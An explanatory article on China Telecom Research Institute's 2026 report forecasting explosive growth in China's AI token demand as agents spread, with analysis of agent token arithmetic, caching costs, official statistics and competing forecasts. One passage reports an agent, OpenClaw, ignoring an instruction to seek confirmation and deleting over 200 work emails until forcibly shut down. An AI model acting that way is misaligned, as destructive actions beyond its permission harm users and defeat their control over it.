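# China Telecom's 2026 report on the shift from AI models to AI agents

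## What the report says and who wrote it

The *Research Report on AI Infrastructure Development in the Agent Era (2026)* (智能体时代AI基础设施发展研究报告) is a study by the China Telecom Research Institute, the research arm of one of China's three large state-owned telecommunications carriers. The researchers argue that China's AI industry is moving from a contest over large AI models and the computing power behind them to a new business in agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. They expect agents to multiply China's use of AI, and the computing power it requires, within a few years.

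The report became widely known on Saturday 12 September 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV covered it. Wang Shiyu 王世玉 and Sun Jiwei 孙蓟潍 (2026) wrote the item, *我国词元需求呈现爆发式增长 预计2026年消耗量将达到10亿亿*, whose headline describes explosive growth in China's demand for tokens, the units in which models read and write. Copies spread within hours, including a shortened version that the National Business Daily 每经网 (2026) had online under the same headline by 16:35 Beijing time. CCTV Finance 央视财经 repeated the figures that evening in *爆发式增长，今年或达10亿亿* (2026). Bloomberg published an article in English that day, and Stan (2026) linked to it in *China’s AI industry is moving from models to agents*, written for the technology site The Next Web. By 14 September the newspaper Shanghai Securities News had further growth figures, which Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻 relayed in *中国电信研究院报告显示：未来2-3年我国算力需求年均增长近10倍*. Most of the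 Chinese coverage is based on the one CCTV item, so the number of outlets repeating the forecasts doesn't show how well anyone has checked them.

Stan's headline describes the document as a state report, which could suggest a government plan or an official statistic. The Chinese state does own China Telecom, but the report's numbers are forecasts by the company's researchers, and appearing on state television does not make them policy. The government's own plan for agents comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, which wants agents and new-generation smart devices to reach an adoption rate above 90 percent by 2030, according to *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026), an article from the Korean service of Xinhua, the state news agency. There is also an official statistic on token use. In March 2026 the National Data Administration, the government's data agency, put China's average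 above 140 trillion tokens a day, a figure that CCTV.com 央视网 repeated in June in *智能时代的“用电量”！这个爆火的硬核新词，正在重塑千行百业* (2026). China Telecom also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells tokens in monthly packages, as Gong Biying 宫碧莹 reported in *梳理运营商的新增“计费单元”——词元* (2026), and plans gigawatt-scale computing parks, according to Caixin 财新网 in *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026).

Rao Shaoyang (饶少阳), who heads the institute's research unit for industry and enterprise strategy (行业与企业战略研究所), speaks for the institute in the coverage. CCTV names no authors for the report, so it is unclear whether Rao wrote any of it, but most of the numbers attributed to it became public through Rao's statements. Qian Ling, chief expert at the rival carrier China Mobile, also speaks in the CCTV item. Qian discusses how many tokens China Mobile produces and how it manages them, not the institute's research.

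### The terms

A *model* is a trained neural network that produces output from input. The models here are mostly large language models. For example, when someone types "What is the weather like in Beijing today?", the model writes a reply.

An *agent* is a program in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Chen Xi, a researcher at an academy under China's state planning commission, similarly defined an agent to Xinhua as a system based on a large language model that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes an agent at a warehouse in Nanjing run by the equipment maker ZTE. At night, it goes through the next day's production orders, identifies the materials that the lines will need most, and has them moved closer before the morning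 shift.

A *token* is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. CCTV.com splits the Chinese version of the weather question into five tokens: 今天 (today), 北京 (Beijing), 天气 (weather), 怎么样 (how is it) and the question mark. Its rule of thumb is that a token equals one and a half or two Chinese characters. Pictures and sound are also measured in tokens, and a minute of AI-generated video at modest resolution uses more than a million. The National Data Administration settled on the official Chinese word, 词元 (roughly "word unit"), in March 2026, according to CCTV News 央视新闻. Its report *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026) compares tokens to the units on an electricity or gas meter. The comparison helps explain why a carrier's researchers would measure demand for AI in tokens, since sellers of AI services already meter and price their services by the token,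 much as carriers have long done with mobile data.

*Training* is the computation that builds or improves a model, and *inference* is the computation done each time someone uses it. The steelmaker Baosteel, one of CCTV.com's cases, has a system that judges the state of a steelmaking furnace in place of an experienced worker. Baosteel trained it on data from decades of production, and it performs inference every time it takes in live readings from a furnace and adjusts the settings. Stan contrasts the two by cost, saying that training happens once for a given model while inference costs money with every use. In practice developers keep retraining their models, but the contrast holds well enough for reading the forecasts.

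Training and inference both draw on *computing power* (算力), the capacity for AI calculations that chips in data centres supply.

### The central claim

Wang and Sun open their item by saying that China's demand for tokens is growing explosively as the AI industry's focus shifts from competition in large models and computing power to deploying agents at scale and making money from applications.

In Chinese, that sentence opens with the shift to agents as background and makes its main statement about tokens, but this order is lost in English. The Chinese headline leads with token demand, while Stan's leads with the shift, so an English reader could easily think the institute set out to show that the industry had changed course. CCTV's wording suggests that the researchers more or less assume the shift and ask how it will affect demand. Evidence that the shift is happening would have to come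 from elsewhere, such as what Chinese companies sell and what their customers pay for.

规模落地 means putting something into use on a large scale (落地 is literally "to land"), and 应用变现 means making money from applications. "Building agents" is a looser translation because it doesn't imply that anyone uses or pays for the agents. Stan's "deploying and selling AI agents" is closer, though a little narrower than the Chinese, in which the money could come from any application of AI.

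The institute says the industry's main focus is shifting away from competition in models and computing power. It does not forecast that computing power will matter less, and Rao expects the need for it to grow nearly tenfold a year.

The Shanghai Securities News summary uses stronger language than CCTV's. It calls the change a "strategic turn" (战略转向) rather than a shift of focus, and the competition a race (竞赛). "Strategic turn" suggests a deliberate decision, while "shift of focus" could also describe many companies drifting the same way because they see customers there. It is unclear from the two summaries which wording is closer to the report's own, so CCTV's plainer wording is the safer guide.

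CCTV also reports part of the institute's reasoning, which is that AI is entering a stage in which agents are its main form. The institute says agents hide the complexity of the technology and make it widely available, so that members of the public and companies without specialist skills can complete complicated tasks from start to finish. CCTV does not explain how this leads to more tokens, but the argument is probably that more people can hand work to AI, and that they can hand over whole jobs where they used to ask single questions. The first effect is on the number of users and the second is on the amount of computation per task, and the two could turn out very differently.

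### The forecasts

The Chinese unit 亿 (*yi*) is 100 million. The token forecasts use 亿亿, which is 100 million times 100 million, or 10¹⁶, so Rao's forecast of 10亿亿 for 2026 is 10¹⁷, or 100 quadrillion. Capital expenditure, in the fifth row of the table, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres.

| What | When | Forecast | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in China in a year | 2026 | 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) | Rao, on CCTV |
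| Tokens used in China in a year | 2030 | more than 35 quintillion (3.5 × 10¹⁹) | Rao, on CCTV |
| China's demand for computing power | next two to three years | average growth of nearly tenfold a year | Rao, on CCTV |
| Inference's share of China's computing-power market | 2029 | 80 percent | Rao, on CCTV |
| AI capital expenditure by China's leading technology companies | 2026 | close to 600 billion yuan (about $89 billion), over 10 percent of the country's total investment | CCTV, with only "data show"; The Next Web credits the report |
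| Active AI agents worldwide | 2026 | nearly 80 million | an unnamed international research firm, cited by CCTV |
| Active AI agents worldwide | 2030 | 2.216 billion | the same firm |

Rao also gave a compound growth rate for tokens of nearly twelvefold a year, which does not match the two totals. Shanghai Securities News reported a rate of about 333 percent a year.

The last column matters because the accounts attribute the figures differently. CCTV attributes the token and computing forecasts to Rao. Shanghai Securities News attributes the token totals to the report itself, which is probably right, since Rao was speaking about it as a senior member of the institute. The source of the spending figure is less clear. Wang and Sun introduce it with 数据显示 ("data show"), a stock phrase in Chinese news writing that doesn't identify a source, and they place it after the China Mobile interview, well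 away from Rao's remarks. Stan nevertheless credits the report, at least for the comparison with total investment. That may be correct, or it may be an inference from the figure's appearance in the same item. Until the origin is clear, the 600 billion yuan is best treated as a figure that CCTV broadcast alongside the report.

The agent count covers the whole world, while every other row is about China. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a figure of 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026, taken from a different report. If both counts use the same definition of an active agent, China has about 6 percent of the world's total this year. That is far from certain, because a single company may run dozens of agents (ZTE has more than 80 at its Nanjing base), and one firm may count each agent while another counts only the product they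 belong to.

Stan also makes a smaller mistake about the inference forecast, calling 2029 China's "crossover", the point at which inference overtakes training. In the Chinese coverage, 2029 is the year inference reaches 80 percent of the market. Rao expects inference to far exceed training, but the coverage gives no date for when it overtakes training. Inference would normally have passed 50 percent some time before reaching 80 percent in 2029.

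Investors took up the figures at once. On the Saturday night, the Securities Times 证券时报 presented them as good news for the market in *周末利好来了，爆发式增长，事关万亿赛道* (2026). Analysts in the article said that the use of tokens creates demand for computing power, cloud platforms bill for it, and applications turn it into revenue. They considered infrastructure the most certain of these opportunities, with a potential market of more than a trillion yuan. The article presents the report's argument to shareholders without adding evidence that the predicted token use will materialise.

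The full text of the report does not appear to be openly available, so this account of its contents relies on press coverage. Neither CCTV's item nor the Shanghai Securities News summary explains how the institute made its forecasts. The missing details include what the researchers counted as a token used in China, whether they started from the National Data Administration's measurements, how many agents and tokens per task they assumed, and whether they allowed for chips and models becoming more efficient. Rao gives single figures without ranges, even for 2030. Forecasts of this size usually depend heavily on one or two growth assumptions, and a modest change in either, compounded over four years, could change the 2030 total severalfold.

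## How an agent works and why it uses more tokens than a chatbot

Most agents run on the same simple loop, so one of the missing assumptions, the number of tokens an agent uses per task, can be roughly estimated. The estimate can be checked against measurements that several research groups published during 2026.

### One run from start to finish

One example is a repair to xarray, a Python library for labelled scientific data. When users of an older version stacked two dimensions of a dataset into one, labels stored in a compact number format came back in a wider one. No error message appeared, but code that relied on the compact format could stop working.

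An agent that fixes this bug consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness starts by sending the model standing instructions, a list of tools and the bug report, which sets the goal. The model replies with a short plan and a command, such as a search of the library's files for the stacking function. A model can only write text, so the harness runs the command. It then adds the command and the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The context is all the tokens the model reads before producing its next output.

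The same thing happens at each later step. The model opens the right file, writes a short script that reproduces the bug, edits the code and issues a command to run the library's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the context and the model tries something else. When the tests pass, the model writes a summary and signals that it has finished, and the harness stops.

A simple chatbot runs its model once to answer the question "how do I fix this?" The agent runs its model at every step, and each call has to include the history so far because the model retains nothing between calls.

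Thirty steps is a realistic length for a job like this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with tests that show whether a repair works. One run they traced, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a bug in an astronomy library, took 31 rounds. The model planned in round 1, was reading test files and reproducing the bug in round 10, ran tests in round 23 and wrote its summary in round 31. Across all its runs, the model spent 30 percent of its rounds exploring the code and 34 percent fixing it.

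### Counting the tokens

Suppose the starting context is S tokens long and each step adds d tokens, made up of the model's command and the result. The first call reads S tokens, the second reads S + d, and call number k reads S + (k − 1)d. Over n steps the model reads

S + (S + d) + … + (S + (n − 1)d) = nS + d·n(n − 1)/2

With S = 5,000, d = 2,000 and n = 30, the first term is 150,000 and the second is 2,000 × 435 = 870,000, so the total is 1.02 million input tokens.

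| Step | Tokens read at this step | Tokens read so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 |
| 30 | 63,000 | 1,020,000 |

A single chat answer takes perhaps one or two thousand tokens, so the run uses 500 to 1,000 times as many. Very little of that is new text, since the context at step 30 holds only 63,000 tokens and the model has processed each of them about 16 times on average. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run of 60 steps would use 3.84 million tokens, nearly four times as many as a run of 30.

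The value of d is about right for at least one office agent. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 million model calls by Deep Research, a Microsoft 365 agent that searches a company's information to answer a request. The median context grew from 9,764 tokens at the first call to 68,118 at the thirtieth, or about 2,000 tokens per call. Growth was faster in the early calls, and thirty calls is a long session for this agent, whose median session has 13.

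Coding agents often start from a much larger context than 5,000 tokens. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median user request led to 4.5 model calls and 227,600 input tokens, or roughly 50,000 per call. With so few calls, the nS term must account for most of the total, since a request made mid-session includes everything that came before it. The average request used 582,500 input tokens, and a tenth of requests used 1.5 million or more. By comparison, earlier production studies found a median prompt of 750 tokens for ordinary text calls to a model.

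Published estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chatbots vary widely. Bai and colleagues found that fixing a bug took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. The AI company Anthropic gave much lower figures in a June 2025 account of its research system, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted. It said that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and that systems of several agents use about 15 times as many.

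Some of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, because repairing software takes many more steps than most tasks people give an agent. Some may come from how tokens were counted, since Anthropic doesn't specify in the quoted passage whether it included context that the model rereads. The baseline is also changing, because Microsoft's Enterprise Chat now uses tools too. Arya and colleagues counted 2.5 model calls per user request there, against 9.4 for Deep Research. Forecasters could cite measurements for multiplying chat use by either four or a thousand, and their totals for the same number of tasks would differ by a factor of 250.

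### What lowers the bill

Caching is the most effective saving. The provider can keep the intermediate results from context the model has already processed, so the next call only has to process what is new. In the example, the model needs to process only 63,000 tokens and could take the other 957,000, or 94 percent, from the cache. The share is similar for real coding agents. In the logs behind *TraceLab* (2026), the cache supplied 95.7 percent of the input, and the median step reread about 119,000 tokens, added 875 and wrote 214.

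Providers charge much less for cached tokens. Bai and colleagues list OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 at the time of their experiments: $1.25 per million fresh input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the model writes 250 tokens at each step, which is close to the Copilot median, the 30-step run costs $1.35 without caching and about $0.27 with it. A chat answer that reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000 costs about one cent. With caching, the agent therefore uses nearly 700 times as many tokens as the chatbot but costs about 26 times as much. As agent use grows, token counts that include rereading will rise much faster than what customers pay.

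The cache doesn't last long. Liu and colleagues found that when Copilot users paused for less than two minutes between requests, the cache supplied at least 95 percent of the input in the median case. After a ten-minute pause, it supplied almost nothing. An agent that works without interruption gets nearly the full discount, while one that waits for a person to approve each stage may lose much of it.

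Summarising old steps reduces the amount of repeated input. In the example, the context after 15 steps is 35,000 tokens long. If the model condenses it to 10,000 at that point, the whole run takes 680,000 input tokens, including the call that writes the summary. That is a third less than without the summary. A report on company agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the security company 360, *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), lists summarising as a common technique, along with filtering out less useful information and keeping only the most recent part of the context.

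In practice the saving is smaller, because changing the context invalidates the cache, and the agent may need what the summary left out. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compressed the tool results that the coding agent Claude Code received. Their most aggressive setting removed 38.4 percent of those tokens but raised the bill by 6.8 percent. Compression could lead the agent to fetch information again or run extra tests. Methods that adapt to the task do better. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) presents one that cut average costs by 18 to 31 percent across five combinations of agent and model. Two fixed token-saving tools raised costs in 12 and 15 of the 30 cases in its breakdown by software project.

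Sending easy steps to a smaller model can also save money, but one model can't use another's cache. After a switch of model in Copilot, the cache supplied only 8 percent of the input on average. Arya and colleagues saw a milder effect in Deep Research, which uses several models. The cache supplied 92.5 percent of its main models' context on consecutive calls, but 45.1 percent after a single call to another kind of model, although the delay or a change of server may explain part of the drop. A model with a low price per token can also use more tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same bugs, and that it solved the fewest of the eight models they tested. Smaller models probably save the most on tasks that need little of the earlier context, such as extracting a date from a document.

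How much these measures save depends on the price list. *TokTier* (2026) recalculated the *TraceLab* data and found that rereading cached context made up 59.5 percent of spending. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, however, Smékal's *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output was 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost. Taking fewer steps helps in both cases because each step adds rereading and output.

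### What raises it

Failed steps use many tokens because the model rereads an already long context with each new attempt. Liu and colleagues found a pattern of tool failures and retries in 9 percent of Copilot requests. These requests typically took 36 model calls, each reading more than 80,000 tokens, or almost three million in total. When a chatbot fails, it returns an error or a bad answer, and the user decides whether to try again.

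The harness adds overhead, including text it inserts into the context and extra model calls it makes in the background. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of 24 hours of traffic from three agents in commercial use, identifies this overhead as major.

Using several agents multiplies the number of contexts. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question into parts and gives each part to another agent with its own context. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that this uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The group outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test. One test question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a task that divides easily into separate searches. Anthropic considered coding harder to divide, according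 to Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*.

Many models also write out long reasoning before they act. Users often don't see it, but providers generally bill it as output, the most expensive kind of token. Smékal ran Kimi K3 at three levels of thinking effort, and the average cost of a run rose from $0.117 at the lowest to $0.561 at the highest. The Copilot figures exclude reasoning tokens, so they understate how much those agents write.

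### Whether more tokens bring more success

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on each of the 500 bugs. Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rose a little from the run with the lowest token use to the second lowest and then levelled off. In the runs with high token use, the agents viewed and edited the same files over and over, which suggests that much of the extra use came from being stuck. The models' predictions of their own token use were mostly too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures, at 0.39 at best.

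Smékal found a narrower spread in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five bugs from the same collection. Repeated runs under identical conditions typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 above or below their average. Variation of either size matters to a company with a monthly budget. It matters less for a national forecast because differences between individual runs average out, though an error in the average would still affect the forecast.

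Research tasks seem to behave differently from coding. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores, according to daniel-guooo in *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*. This finding may be compatible with the coding result. More searching gives an agent more chances to find the answer, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a bug gains nothing by rereading the same file. Anthropic's analysis also considered the choice of model and the number of tool calls, while the coding study held the model and the bug fixed.

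Token use is also only weakly linked to finished work in ordinary jobs. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Commits are a narrow measure, and technical staff often reported in a company survey that they also used agents for analysis, research and planning, so some of the remaining tokens surely contributed to useful work. A steep rise in China's token count would be good evidence that people are using agents more, but much weaker evidence that they are getting more done.

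### Whether people without technical skill can hand over whole tasks

None of the studies above directly tests the institute's claim that people without specialist skills can hand over whole jobs, because none was designed to give tasks to such people. The closest is Smékal's experiment, which varied how well the person asking described the job. The xarray bug was one of its five tasks.

Some runs began with a full specification that listed requirements, edge cases and criteria for success. Others began with only a "user story", a short account of what the user wants and why. The short version raised the average cost by 29.7 percent, and by 115 percent for xarray, but had no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded. Kimi K3 solved four of the five bugs in at least 98 percent of runs and the fifth in 86.3 percent. If vague requests have the same effect more widely, that supports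 the institute's claim and suggests that less skilled users will use more tokens for the same job.

But a layperson would not write the user story for xarray. It includes the line "I need the coordinate dtypes to survive the operation", and its author already knew what had gone wrong. Pasting in the output of a failed test also worked well, and with little thinking effort it was the cheapest option on four of the five tasks. But that output existed only because a programmer had written a test for the bug. An ordinary xarray user might never have noticed the bug, and without the test would have had trouble telling whether the agent had fixed it.

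Five bugs are also a small sample, and results on the full collection of 500 were more mixed with older models. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, most of them from 2025, solved the same 230 bugs, and none solved another 100. Models have improved since then, but software repair suits agents unusually well because they can run the tests themselves and try again.

Company work often has no such test. IDC, a market research firm, found that 34.5 percent of companies' generative AI trials in the Asia-Pacific region went into regular use in 2025, and that about 37 percent of the services in regular use met their business targets. This suggests that roughly one trial in eight met its targets. The figures are only a loose guide to agents, because they cover all generative AI, including plain chatbots, and many trials end because of budget or data access rather than a failure of the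 technology.

CAICT and 360 are more specific about how company agents fail. Agents lose track during complicated reasoning, drift from the goal when breaking a vague task into parts, and make false statements in specialist work. They may also see only fragments of a company's data because access rules hide the rest. CAICT is a state institute that promotes the technology and 360 supplies agents to companies, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the problems. Both want people to be able to take over when an agent attempts something risky or beyond its ability. For public services, they recommend keeping human staff available, since older people and residents of less developed areas may not be used to AI.

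People with little technical skill can probably hand over a whole task to an agent when the result is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. The evidence best supports this claim, which is narrower than the institute's. For other tasks, someone has to know what a good result looks like and what the agent must not touch, and even experts get this wrong. In February 2026, a security specialist at Meta was testing OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer, and had told it not to act without confirmation. While processing a large volume of email, the agent lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 work messages, according to IDC. The specialist had to force the computer to shut down to stop it.

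## The token forecast and its arithmetic

Rao's forecast of 10¹⁷ tokens for 2026 works out to 274 trillion a day, and the forecast of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ for 2030 to 96 quadrillion a day. For China's population of about 1.4 billion, that is about 200,000 tokens per person per day in 2026 and 68 million in 2030, which are small enough numbers to compare with the agent runs described above.

The thirty-step software repair in the previous section took 1.02 million input tokens. Averaged over the whole population, this year's forecast equals one such repair per person every five days, and the 2030 forecast equals 67 per person every day. People could not type that many requests, so most of the tokens would have to come from software that starts work on its own, like ZTE's night-time warehouse agent, or from video, which uses far more tokens than text.

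### The growth rate

The two totals give a much lower growth rate than the nearly 12 times a year that Wang and Sun quote from Rao. A compound rate is the constant yearly factor that leads from the first total to the last. Token use rises 350-fold over the four years from 2026 to 2030, so the factor is

(3.5 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹⁷)^(1/4) = 350^(1/4) ≈ 4.33

Token use would multiply by about 4.3 each year, a growth rate of 333 percent. The Shanghai Securities News summary that 华尔街见闻 relayed includes both numbers. If use grew by a factor of 12 each year, it would multiply by 12⁴ = 20,736 over four years, and China would use about 2 × 10²¹ tokens in 2030, some 60 times Rao's forecast.

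The mistake is almost certainly in the rate, since both accounts give the same totals. It may have come from IDC's *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), which gives a growth rate of 1,154.9 percent a year for China's model-as-a-service market, in which customers pay to call a model on the provider's servers. That is an increase of 11.5 times, or "nearly 12". The resemblance could be a coincidence, because IDC's rate covers only part of the market and runs from 2024 to 2030, so it includes two years of growth from a tiny base.

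### The 2026 forecast and the official count

Most of the national statistics come from the National Data Administration. Its head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that daily token use had passed 30 trillion by the end of that June, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) puts daily use at just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025. *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (Wang Yunshan 王云杉, People's Daily, 2026) reports the agency's figures for the end of 2025 and for March 2026.

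The sources give different figures for daily token use after March. Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026) gives "several hundred trillion" a day in late May, and the National Bureau of Statistics 国家统计局 (2026) used the same vague phrase at a briefing in July. Two sources give precise but different figures for June. CCTV's finance channel reported more than 500 trillion without naming an agency, in an item that the Securities Times carried as *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the figure above 175 trillion, according to CCTV News' *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

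| Date | Tokens a day in China | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| Late May 2026 | several hundred trillion | Xinhua |
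| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | CCTV's finance channel |

The official total for 2025 was about 21.1 quadrillion tokens, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). The institute's forecast of 100 quadrillion for 2026 is 4.7 times that. Whether the forecast is cautious or bold depends on which June figure is right.

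These estimates assume that daily use rose linearly from 100 trillion tokens at New Year to 140 trillion at the end of March, then linearly to the June figure at the end of June. If the June figure is 500 trillion, China used about 40 quadrillion tokens in the first half. Even without further growth, the second half would add 92 quadrillion, bringing the year's total to 132 quadrillion, so the forecast was already too low when CCTV broadcast it. If the June figure is 175 trillion, first-half use was about 25 quadrillion. To meet the forecast, use would then have to average 407 trillion a day from July to December, 2.3 times the June level.

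ByteDance's own numbers cast doubt on both. Its Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March (CGTN, 2026) and 180 trillion in June (TMTPost, *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion*, 2026). One company can't use more tokens than the whole country, so CCID's figure is too low for June unless it excludes something ByteDance counts or is an average over several months.

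The 500 trillion figure also implies an unlikely jump in the use of models other than Doubao. In March, Doubao would have made up 86 percent of the national total, leaving about 20 trillion tokens a day for all other models in China combined. By June, the others would have reached 320 trillion, a 16-fold rise in three months, while Doubao grew by half. Some of Doubao's rivals may have grown very quickly, but the June count probably covers more companies or more kinds of use than the March one.

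Little newer data is available. On 17 November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion" as the latest figure. Earlier that month, the press conference for the World Internet Conference's blue books used the March figure of 140 trillion, as China National Radio reported in *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).

### Other forecasts

The institute's forecast for 2026 is close to at least one independent estimate. iiMedia Research 艾媒咨询, a Chinese market research firm, expects 112 quadrillion tokens, up from 24.6 quadrillion in 2025. IDC expects only 40 quadrillion, a 20-fold rise, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). That implies 2 quadrillion for 2025, a tenth of the official total, so IDC must be measuring something narrower.

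The forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. JPMorgan expects China to use 3,900 quadrillion tokens, about 370 times as many as in 2025, according to Futu's *Is the Spring Festival AI battle just the beginning*. The article gives the 2025 figure as 100 quadrillion, but a 370-fold rise implies about 10.5 quadrillion. Goldman Sachs expects 120 quadrillion a month by 2030, apparently for the whole world.

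| Forecaster | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom Research Institute | – | 100 | 35,000 | 4.3 from 2026 |
| iiMedia | 24.6 | 112 | 7,047 | 2.8 from 2026 |
| JPMorgan | about 10.5 | – | 3,900 | 3.3 from 2025 |
| IDC (narrower count) | about 2 | 40 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs (apparently worldwide) | – | – | 1,440 | – |

*Tokens per year, in quadrillions.*

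The institute's 2030 total is five times iiMedia's, nine times JPMorgan's and 24 times what Goldman Sachs seems to expect for the whole world. Most of the gap with iiMedia comes from compounding a higher growth rate, since the two forecasts start from almost the same figure in 2026. A higher starting point wouldn't make the institute's total much easier to reach. If China uses 132 quadrillion tokens this year, use would still have to quadruple every year to reach 35,000 quadrillion by 2030.

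### What a token count includes

The official statistic counts "token calls" (词元调用量), which TechNode describes as the total processing done by models, not the number of users or models. The rules for counting are still unsettled. On 20 November 2026, Liu promised better standards for metering tokens, billing for them and testing their quality, according to 每经网.

How to count text that a model rereads is an open question. The thirty-step repair reads and writes about 1.03 million tokens in all. Counting cached text only once reduces that to about 70,000, and counting only what the model writes reduces it to 7,500. The same repair could add any of these amounts to a national total, a 137-fold range. The forecasts are so high that the institute probably counts everything.

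The total also combines text and video tokens. CCTV.com puts a minute of generated video at more than a million tokens, about as many as the whole software repair. About an hour of generated video per person per day would account for the entire 2030 forecast without any agents. That is unlikely, but even a modest shift towards video would raise the total a great deal.

Different models also split the same text differently, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. By CCTV.com's rule of thumb, a 3,000-character article is between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. A developer that switched from a tokenizer at the high end of that range to one at the low end would report a quarter less use for the same customer work, and the reverse switch would raise reported use by a third.

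Much of the total is never sold to outside customers. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, estimated that the models of China's public cloud providers would process just over 2 quadrillion tokens in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Surge in Model Token Use to Send China's AI Market Value Soaring* (2025). That is close to IDC's implied figure and again about a tenth of the official total. The other nine tenths presumably include the models inside companies' own apps, such as ByteDance's chatbot, and models that organisations run on their own machines. For example, a company that adds an AI summary to every search result can greatly raise the national count without selling any tokens.

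Several companies may also count the same token. TMTPost 钛媒体's *国家数据局* (2026) reports that Liu described an industry chain of computing lessors, model developers, data firms and technical service firms. If a carrier rents out the servers that run another company's model, or resells access to that model, both companies could count its tokens. Qian Ling told CCTV that China Mobile produced about 3.4 trillion tokens a day last year. It is unclear whether the official total removes duplicates, and resale will matter more as carriers promote their token packages.

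The geographic scope is also unclear. Xinhua's figure is for "China's major models", which have foreign customers, while Rao's forecast is for China. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) describes Saudi government agencies making detailed inquiries at the stand of the Chinese developer MiniMax. Tokens that a Chinese model processes for a user in Riyadh belong in a count of Chinese models but not in a count of use in China.

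Some widely quoted comparisons of Chinese and American models rest on a small sample. 环球网's *Token经济呈现爆发式增长* (2026) cites the broker Soochow Securities' finding that Chinese models handled 7.942 trillion tokens in the last week of April and overtook American ones. That is about 1.1 trillion a day, less than 1 percent of the official national figure for March. The number probably comes from an aggregator, a service that sells access to many companies' models, because IDC says Chinese models similarly overtook American ones on such platforms.

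Even a perfect token count would not measure how much work gets done. Moving a job from a chatbot to an agent multiplies the count even if the result is no better, and the JetBrains engineers' commits barely rose with their token use. If developers got agents to finish the thirty-step repair in fifteen steps, each agent would read 285,000 tokens, and the national count would fall even though the same bugs got fixed.

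### More agents, or more tokens per agent

If agents drive the growth, the 350-fold rise should divide into a rise in the number of agents and a rise in the tokens that each one uses. The count of 4.95 million active agents in China this year comes from the *2026 China Artificial Intelligence Computing Power Development Assessment Report*, published on 21 September. Its forecast for 2030 is 197 million, which TechNode gives as growth of 151.2 percent a year. The division is then

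- growth in agents: 197 / 4.95 ≈ 40-fold
- growth in tokens per agent: 350 / 39.8 ≈ 9-fold, or 72 percent a year

A nine-fold rise in token use per agent is plausible. The number of tokens an agent rereads grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent whose runs became three times as long would use up to nine times as many tokens per run.

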